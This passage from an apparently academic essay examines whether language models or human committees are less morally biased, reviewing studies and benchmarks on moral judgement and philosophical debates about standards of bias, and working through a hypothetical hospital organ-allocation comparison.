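In another case, a hospital director could move his severely ill son to a better hospital, but the transfer would infect nurses there and kill them. Forty-seven percent of the people would move him, and both models refused. Whether someone prefers the models' answer depends on whether they think a parent may put his child's life ahead of the nurses' lives, and the percentages can't show who is right.

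Barabadi and colleagues also found that the two models usually rated doing nothing near the bottom of a seven-point scale of morality. Yet Cheung and colleagues had found that models of about the same age strongly favoured inaction. The studies used different dilemmas and different formats, and a strong tendency to answer "no" would affect yes/no answers but not ratings. The results may also soon be out of date. When Barabadi and colleagues tried newer versions, ChatGPT 5 matched ChatGPT 4's choices in 82.4 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Sonnet 3.5's in 70.6 percent.

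Another problem with asking people whether they agree with a model's judgement is that their answers partly depend on what they think of machines. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants saw moral judgements by people and by two old GPT-3.5 models, without being told which were which. Overall, they agreed less with judgements they believed came from a machine, whether or not that belief was correct. Yet in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the models' judgements than with the human ones.

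### Scoring against labelled answers

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give each question a correct answer, which avoids comparing models directly with people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used three such benchmarks to study whether a model can improve its moral judgements without human labels. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B.

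The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few randomly labelled examples and searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together. A set scores higher if the model can predict each label from the others, and lower if the labels contradict each other. The method revises the labels step by step, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it. Researchers can then train the model on the final labels.

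To measure social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. They counted it as an error when a model rejected a statement. The error rate was 11.97 percent for models without fine-tuning, 9.85 percent for chatbot versions, and 4.1 percent for the new method.

These errors may not all have been moral. Some groups lack equal legal rights in some countries, so a model that rejects a statement that they have them may be describing the world correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested versions saying that people *should* have these rights, and all the models made far fewer errors on those. The second wording tests moral bias better, because only a moral view would lead a model to reject it.

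The method needs no human labels in training, but it still depends on human moral judgement. Consistency alone doesn't show whether a set of labels is right, since reversing every label can leave the set just as consistent. The choice between the two sets presumably depends on what the model has learned from text that people wrote. Alizadeh and colleagues also needed the answers already in the benchmark to show that the method reduced errors.

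These results also suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always make models more biased. Cheung and colleagues found that it gave Llama 3.1 a yes/no bias, but here the chatbot versions made slightly fewer social-bias errors than the models without fine-tuning. The findings are compatible because the two teams used different standards.

### Do moral benchmarks have a ground truth?

LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025), argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark for face recognition works because there is a fact about whose face is in the picture. Researchers who mark moral answers as correct assume that there are similar facts about morality, an assumption LaCroix and Luccioni think is rarely justified. They particularly object to benchmarks made from dilemmas. Philosophers invented cases like the footbridge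 dilemma to expose conflicts between moral theories, so a single correct answer is hardest to defend in these cases. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say whose values a system should match.

The criticism of dilemmas is right, and it applies to any study that scores choices about runaway trolleys. But LaCroix and Luccioni go too far in concluding that a moral benchmark is impossible. A benchmark doesn't need to cover all of morality or assume that moral truths are independent of what people think. If a hospital adopts the rule that nobody gets priority for a liver because of social standing, it can write test cases with correct answers under that rule. The score would measure how well a system follows the rule, and anyone who accepts the rule could use it as a measure of moral bias.

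Existing benchmarks are less explicit about their standard. In the ETHICS benchmark, which supplied the sentences about who deserves what, the labels came from annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. The benchmark leaves out cases on which they disagreed too much. This makes the labels a more reliable record of what those annotators thought. But it can't remove a mistake that most of them shared, so a model that corrected such a mistake would lose points.

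A perfect score on such a test would not establish moral competence. Haas and colleagues make this criticism of current tests in a 2026 *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind and several universities. A program that called every sentence fair would pass an invariance test on pronouns, which checks that the verdict stays the same when the pronouns change. Researchers can guard against this by also changing a feature that should matter, such as by replacing "because I work hard" with a bad reason, and checking that the verdict changes. This makes the test harder to pass by accident, but it requires a further moral premise about which reasons are good.

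### Is a less biased model a better judge?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove human-like cognitive biases from models. They accept that developers should reduce social stereotypes, but point out that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that whether a shortcut works depends on the situation. Correcting a bias also means taking a position on what the unbiased choice would be. For example, a self-driving car that swerves to hit one pedestrian instead of three is no more neutral than one that drives on.

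This is a good argument against treating a lower omission-bias score as an improvement in itself. The results for Grok 4.3 and for step-by-step reasoning support it, since less omission bias came with more action bias. Dentella and colleagues extend the argument to biases found only in models, including the yes/no bias, where it is less convincing. It is hard to think of when anyone would benefit from advice that depends on whether they asked about leaving or staying. But they are right that removing this bias doesn't determine what the advice should be.

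### Less biased than humans?

None of these studies shows that a language model has less moral bias than people. Only Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same invariance tests, and their models, all from 2024, did worse. Huang and Lee and colleagues tested newer models but didn't run the same tests on people. Fernandes and colleagues didn't either, so we don't know whether gender influences Grok 4 more or less than it influences a human reader of the same sentences. Alizadeh and colleagues showed that their method made fewer errors than other ways of using the same models, but not that it made fewer errors than people.

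The evidence also doesn't show that models are generally more biased than people. The newest models in these studies are from the first half of 2026 or the summer, and Huang's results differ greatly between models, and even between settings of one model. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning might well be less sensitive to wording than the average person, but finding out would require giving people the same questions.

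A hospital could run such a comparison by giving its ethics committee and a model the same pairs of patient files, where the two patients in each pair differ only in social standing, and counting how often each changed its verdict. If the model changed its verdict less often, and also responded properly to differences in medical need, the hospital could say that this model, at this setting, was less biased by social standing than this committee. That would not show that the model was less biased about age, or that it was right about who should get a liver.

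## Can one judge be less biased than another while the standard is disputed?

A hospital deciding whether to replace its ethics committee with a machine needs to know only which of the two is the better judge. People can often rank two options without knowing what the best possible option is, so perhaps they can tell which of two judges is less biased without knowing exactly what morality requires. Even if they can, someone who rejects the ranking may ask what entitles the hospital to act on it.

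### Ranking without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to theories of justice that start by describing a perfectly just society. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, points out that knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and that someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without having a perfect picture in mind. When Sen was writing, more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance. A country that solved only this problem would be more just than before, though still far from perfectly just.

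Sen adds that even a description of the ideal would not be enough to rank the alternatives. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes income unfairly, and we can't tell from a description of a perfect society which fault is worse. The same is true when judges have different faults, as with the chatbot that favours nobody but deceives more patients than doctors do.

Sen's critics reply that his examples are too easy. A reviewer in La Vie des idées (2010) notes that everyone agrees to compare mountains by height, whereas disagreements about justice are partly about what to measure. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, accepts that a society with arbitrary arrests is more unjust than an otherwise identical one without them, but says that people need a theory only for harder comparisons, such as whether arbitrary arrests are worse than widespread destitution.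 Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) goes further, arguing that working out how to weigh different principles requires a theory of the ideal.

That last claim seems too strong, because we can weigh two faults without describing a society, or a judge, that has neither. But the critics are right that Sen's argument removes only the need to know what a perfect society or judge would be like. To call one judge less biased than another, we still need to know what counts as an improvement and, if the judges have different faults, how serious each fault is. Sen accepts that some comparisons will have no answer, but he thinks we can do a great deal with the ones on which people agree.

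For some decisions, it also matters how much better one option is. Suppose a hospital can either make a small improvement to its committee for certain or try to build a machine that has a 50 percent chance of being a larger improvement. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, explains that a ranking alone doesn't help with this kind of choice. The two projects are equally good bets if the larger improvement is exactly twice as big, but a ranking doesn't show how much bigger it is.

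### When removing a fault makes things worse

Removing a judge's known bias may not be an improvement. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, it isn't always best to meet all the others. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, illustrate the general idea with a patient who needs one pill for a heart condition and another to control the first pill's debilitating side effects. Taking both is best, but taking only one may be worse than taking neither. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem itself can apply wherever people trade off several criteria, including moral ones.

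Biases can interact in the same way. Suppose patients from poor districts ought to receive an average priority score of 60 for a liver transplant. Their medical records understate how urgent their cases are, which lowers the score by 8 points, and the committee adds 6 points because it feels sorry for them. The average is then 58, only 2 points too low. If a machine copies the committee but leaves out the sympathy, the average falls to 52, which is 8 points too low. Leaving out the sympathy removes a bias but makes the total error four times as large.

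This doesn't happen with every pair of faults. Hammerton and Patra contrast the heart patient with someone who has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, who would benefit from either treatment alone. Similarly, if one fault affects only patients from poor districts and another affects only patients from rich ones, correcting either is a gain. Schwarz, a philosopher who has also written about the theorem, suggests that it is still best to get as close as possible to the ideal if we describe the options by features that are valuable in themselves, and if more of each is always better. An accurate score is arguably valuable in itself here, but the absence of sympathy is not. The hospital should therefore compare the judges' final scores instead of counting how many biases each has lost, and to do that it needs some idea of what the scores should be.

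### A comparison on which three moral views agree

Suppose judges rate how wrong it would be to refuse a liver to various patients whose heavy drinking damaged their own. The scale runs from 0 (not wrong) to 100 (as wrong as anything could be). The right average rating is 48, 51 or 54 under three moral views that differ about how far people are responsible for their illnesses. People's average rating is 60, machine X's is 56 and machine Y's is 45. The table gives each judge's distance from the right average under each view.

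| | If 48 is right | If 51 is right | If 54 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (60) | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Machine X (56) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine Y (45) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Machine X is closer than people to the right average on all three views, so someone who is sure that one of the views is correct, but has no idea which, can conclude that X is less biased than people on these cases. All three views put the right average below both ratings, so it cancels out when the two distances are compared, as the unknown score does in an invariance test. X is therefore 60 − 56 = 4 points closer whichever view is correct. The Andersons would not let a machine act on its own where ethicists disagree about the right verdict, but people who disagree about the verdict can still agree about which judge is closer to it.

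Machine Y is closer than people if the right average is 48 or 51, but further away if it is 54. Whether Y is less biased overall depends on how much weight each view gets. With equal weights, Y's average distance is 6 points and people's is 9. More generally, let p₄₈, p₅₁ and p₅₄ be the probabilities that someone gives to the three views. Y's expected distance is smaller than people's if

p₅₄ < 3p₄₈ + p₅₁

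Someone who considers the first two views equally likely would have to be more than two-thirds confident in the third to expect people to be closer. But a cautious hospital might, rather than average across the views, reject any machine that does worse than people on even one plausible view. This rule would exclude Y whatever the probabilities.

An average can also hide favouritism. Machine X might reach its average of 56 by rating the refusal at 32 when the patient is a woman and 80 when the patient is a man, with equal numbers of each. If people give 60 for both, and sex makes no moral difference, then on all three views people's ratings are closer than X's to the correct one for both women and men. So besides comparing averages, the hospital should run invariance tests and look at the errors in individual cases.

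### Who chooses the views and the cases?

The agreement about machine X depends on which views are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth view, that addiction is an illness like any other and the right average is 62. X is 6 points from that average and people are 2 points from it, so the views no longer agree. X is closer than people exactly when the right average is below 58, the midpoint between X's average of 56 and people's average of 60. A company that sells X would have a reason to leave out the fourth view.

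Putting every view on the list would not help, because if two judges have different averages, each is closer than the other to some possible standard, such as one equal to their own average. Somebody has to decide which views to take seriously. Valentini raises a similar problem for Sen, who wants public reasoning about justice to include perspectives from all over the world. Some people believe that women are inferior to men. If their views count, there may be nothing on which everyone agrees, and if they don't count, the discussion already assumes that people are morally equal.

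So even comparing X with people requires a moral premise, though a weaker one than a complete moral theory. The hospital only has to defend the claim that the right average is below 58, without choosing between 48, 51 and 54. Whether it can do that depends on the arguments about addiction. It must also translate each view into a number, which is difficult for views that address only whether a refusal is permissible.

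Even if everyone accepts the same moral standard, the choice of test cases can change which judge appears less biased. Suppose a machine's ratings are off by an average of 4 points in cases about drinking and 12 in cases about age, while people's are off by 12 and 8. If half the test cases concern drinking and half concern age, the machine's average error is 8 points and people's is 10. If only a fifth concern drinking and the rest concern age, the machine's average error is 10.4 points and people's is 8.8.

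The hospital could reduce this problem by using the mix of cases it expects to see. It would then know which judge makes smaller errors on the hospital's own cases, but not which is the better moral reasoner in general. It would also have to decide whether a 10-point error about age is as serious as a 10-point error about drinking.

### People's own judgements, corrected

Researchers could measure a judge against what people would think if they were better informed and less biased, instead of choosing among moral theories. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, an article in the Journal of Practical Ethics, proposes a way to do this for kidney transplants. The article begins with a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others.

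Most people accept that ignorance, confusion and bias make moral judgements worse, and they criticise others' judgements for these faults. The proposal corrects what people say by standards they already hold. It draws on ideal observer theories in moral philosophy, which hold, roughly, that we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, suggested a similar correction in the 1970s when he argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

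The researchers first ask people which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion, wealth and several other features should not matter. Almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. The researchers then edit the list and check it with new participants.

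Next, participants choose between pairs of patients in which the relevant features conflict, or flip a coin if they see no significant difference. A computer learns to predict each person's choices. Finally, the researchers try to predict what that person would choose without the three sources of error. They can provide more information and see whether the answer changes, or show fewer features at once to see whether the person was confused. To reduce bias, they can leave out features such as race. A postcode might still reveal a patient's race, so they can then compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney.

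The resulting program could show the surgeon at 3 a.m. what he or she would probably decide if better informed and less biased. If that differed from the surgeon's first choice, the surgeon would have a reason to think again. The researchers claim that such corrected judgements are evidence of what is right, not that they are always right.

This approach risks circularity. The article counts a judgement as biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it. Removing the bias therefore requires a premise about which features are irrelevant, just as an invariance test does. If the corrected judgements then serve as the standard of unbiased judgement, that standard will include whatever the researchers assumed about relevance.

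The circularity is harmless when the surgeon already accepts the premise, for example that race is irrelevant to who gets a kidney. The proposal is therefore a good way to find biases that people would themselves want to lose.

The method is less useful where people's views about what is relevant may be biased. Most of the participants said that a patient's past smoking, drinking and drug use should affect the decision. This view may reflect a sound principle about responsibility or a prejudice against addicts. Either way, the method would build it into the standard as one of the participants' values. More information might change some people's minds, but someone has to choose what information to give them, and a lecture on the causes of addiction might have a different effect from one on the shortage of organs.

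The other corrections also require judgement. The researchers recognise that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context, since a feature may deserve more weight when other features are present. They also count excessive emotion as a source of error, but people with different moral views will disagree about how much emotion is excessive. They admit that editing the list of features requires assumptions and can let bias in, so they want new participants to check it.

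Corrected human judgement could still help the hospital compare its machines. Suppose people's average rating for refusing a liver to a heavy drinker drops from 60 to 53 once they know the relevant medical facts. If 53 is the standard, machine X is off by 3 points, uncorrected people by 7 and machine Y by 8. But if the hospital has trained one of the machines to predict the corrected judgements, that machine would do well because it had learned the standard, and its score would be no evidence that the standard was right.

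### Compromise or evidence?

The hospital may be unable to find a comparison that everyone accepts. On one of the three readings of the original objection, people might know a correct moral standard and still be unable to get others to agree on it. But a system that makes decisions about all of them has to be designed in some way. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an AI should decide when the people it affects disagree about what is morally right.

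Other disagreements are easier to handle. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, what matters is the truth, and their opinions are evidence about it. Robinson calls a method that uses a disagreement as evidence an epistemic solution. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, so they need a fair compromise. Robinson calls a method that aims at this a compromise solution or, in an earlier poster, a political solution.

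Moral disagreement resembles both cases. Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. If there is a fact about this, as Robinson assumes, one of them is wrong, and an AI could treat their opinions as evidence. It might assign each opinion a probability of one half and recommend the donation, because neglecting a real obligation would be much worse than giving money away unnecessarily. But Emma and Fred also have to live with the decision, which is a reason to look for something both can accept.

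A designer could also apply a single moral theory or a set of agreed principles, which Robinson calls a moral solution. Designers take a risk if they choose a theory because they believe it, and a search for agreed principles can succeed only as far as people agree. Robinson therefore thinks the main choice is between compromise and evidence.

That choice can affect which judge seems less biased. Suppose 20 percent of the people whom the hospital serves think that the right average rating for refusing a liver to a heavy drinker is 48, 20 percent think it is 51, and 60 percent think it is 54. If the hospital holds a vote and adopts the majority's view, machine Y is 9 points away from the standard and the committee, which gives the same ratings as people in general, is only 6 points away. But if the hospital treats the percentages as the probabilities that each view is correct, Y's expected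 distance is

0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.2

while the committee's is 7.8. Y is worse than the committee on the first approach and slightly better on the second. X is better than the committee on both.

Robinson considers several reasons for preferring one approach and finds none decisive. A vote may seem more acceptable to the public, but a method that gives everyone's opinion equal weight as evidence could be just as acceptable. The epistemic approach aims directly at the moral truth, but the designers must decide what counts as moral evidence, and they may be less sure about that than about many moral questions. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, ordinary people's opinions may not be good evidence.

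People may also disagree about how to resolve their disagreement. Suppose some people think the law should require seat belts and others think this violates their freedom. An AI could settle the question by a vote, but some people might object to voting on moral questions. It could then treat their opinions about voting as evidence, but others might object to that. However many times this repeats, the designers must choose a method for the AI to start with, without complete agreement or certainty.

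Robinson concludes that every design carries some moral risk, meaning the chance of getting something morally wrong and how much would be lost as a result. Designers should choose the method with the least risk. Which method that is depends on the quality of the information. A vote that infers people's views about health care from their Amazon shopping may be riskier than a careful use of moral philosophers' opinions, but better survey data could reverse this.

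The argument is convincing as far as it goes, because choosing a voting rule is as much a moral decision as choosing a theory. But people with different moral views will also disagree about how risky a method is. A utilitarian, for example, will see little risk in a program that maximises happiness. Robinson's advice is most useful when one option is safer by everyone's standards. Machine X is such an option if the three views are the only ones worth considering.

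### Is it wrong to impose a disputed standard?

Calling a system biased can be a way of exercising power. If a regulator calls a bank's algorithm biased, the bank may have to change it, pay compensation or stop using it. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), a paper in *Bioethics*, argues that such demands must be publicly justified. On this view, someone may use power to demand that others do something only if nobody could reasonably disagree that they ought to do it.

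The paper opens with a case called Bank Loan, in which an algorithm grants loans to members of an ethnic minority less often than to members of the majority. The difference disappears among applicants with similar income, assets, education and credit history. But the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people will say the algorithm is unbiased because it correctly estimates who will repay, while others will call it biased because it passes on the effects of injustice and widens the wealth gap.

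The paper claims that most accounts of algorithmic bias side with the second group because they make two contested assumptions. The first is an egalitarian view of justice, on which inequality is bad in itself. The second is that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong. Some people reject the first assumption and care only about how well the worst-off do, or whether everyone has enough. Libertarians object only to distributions that result from force, theft or deception.

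An example from eye care shows how these views can disagree. Trained staff detect 90 percent of the cases of a diabetic eye disease that need a specialist. An algorithm detects 97 percent in one ethnic group and 100 percent in everyone else. It helps both groups but creates an inequality between them, which an egalitarian will regret. Someone who thinks that patients are entitled only to a decent standard of care may see nothing wrong with it. The paper therefore concludes that a regulator should not call this algorithm biased.

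But if the algorithm detects only 89 percent of the cases in the first group, using it on everyone is wrong on all these views. Patients in that group get worse care than they would have from the staff. Even a libertarian can object, because patients expect the normal standard of care and the doctor is in effect deceiving them.

Against the second assumption, the paper points out that Taylor Swift's concerts may increase unjust inequalities, since prejudice against other performers helps her succeed, yet it isn't wrong for her to sell tickets. Similarly, a hospital may use an algorithm that widens a gap in care if it isn't the hospital's job to correct the injustice behind the gap. The paper ends with a definition of its own. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if it meets three conditions:

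1. It is less accurate for that group than for others.
2. Using it violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice.
3. Nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves its users shirking their responsibilities.

If the bank's algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, it fails the first condition and is not biased by this definition.

The paper is right that a word like "bias" can bring in a theory of justice that no one has argued for, but it overstates how egalitarian the usual definitions are. One definition it quotes refers to errors that create "unfair outcomes", and a libertarian can accept this definition while disagreeing about which outcomes are unfair. The criticism applies better to definitions that count any worsening of an existing inequality as bias.

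The new definition is also too narrow to cover moral bias. Suppose the liver system predicts survival equally well for directors and cleaners, then adds points for social standing. Nearly everyone would call it biased, but it doesn't meet the first condition because its predictions are no less accurate for cleaners. The paper also allows a philosopher in a seminar, or a chief executive judging her own company's product, to call an algorithm biased without meeting the requirement. A charge of bias may therefore be true even when a regulator has no right to enforce it.

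The paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if it is rational, would persist if both people reasoned flawlessly, rests on equally good evidence, and occurs between people who are adequately motivated by morality. This strict test keeps the requirement from ruling out every law. For example, the paper argues that even libertarians must accept some vaccine mandates, because going unvaccinated in a pandemic endangers other people.

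But nobody reasons flawlessly, so nobody can observe which disagreements would survive. Applying the test means predicting where perfect reasoning would lead, and people tend to predict that it would lead to their own view. The paper has to make such predictions too. It treats libertarianism as reasonable but rejects versions that permit racial discrimination, arguing that they can't explain why the disrespect and harm involved are not wrong. That argument is good, but it is a moral one, and an egalitarian might use the same kind of argument to conclude that libertarianism as a whole is unreasonable. The dispute about justice therefore remains, as a dispute about which theories are reasonable.

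The requirement may also fail to meet its own standard. It bars regulators and activists from making certain accusations, which is a moral demand, and philosophers disagree about whether that demand is correct. Robinson makes a similar point about the rule that nobody may presuppose a contested moral claim when deciding what to do about a moral disagreement. If people also disagree about how to make such decisions, and that is a moral question, nobody can follow the rule. A defender of public justification could reply that people who reject the requirement are not reasoning flawlessly, but those people can say the same about its defenders.

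Another problem is that the most permissive reasonable theory always prevails. The paper defends this by arguing that demanding more would treat people as if others could push them around. But the bank also has power over loan applicants. If the regulator says nothing, the bank applies its own view of fairness, and an applicant who reasonably rejects that view has to live with it. Public justification restrains a system's critics more than its owners, unless the owners must also justify their decisions to the people affected.

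*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* nevertheless identifies a real difference between the two machines that rate refusals of livers. If every reasonable view puts the right average below 58, the hospital can justify its claim that X is less biased than its committee to anyone with a reasonable view. It can't do the same for Y while it is reasonable to think the right average is 54. If the right average is 48, Y is in fact the least biased of the three judges. But a patient who reasonably believes the right average is 54 could accept all the hospital's measurements and still deny that Y is an improvement on the committee.
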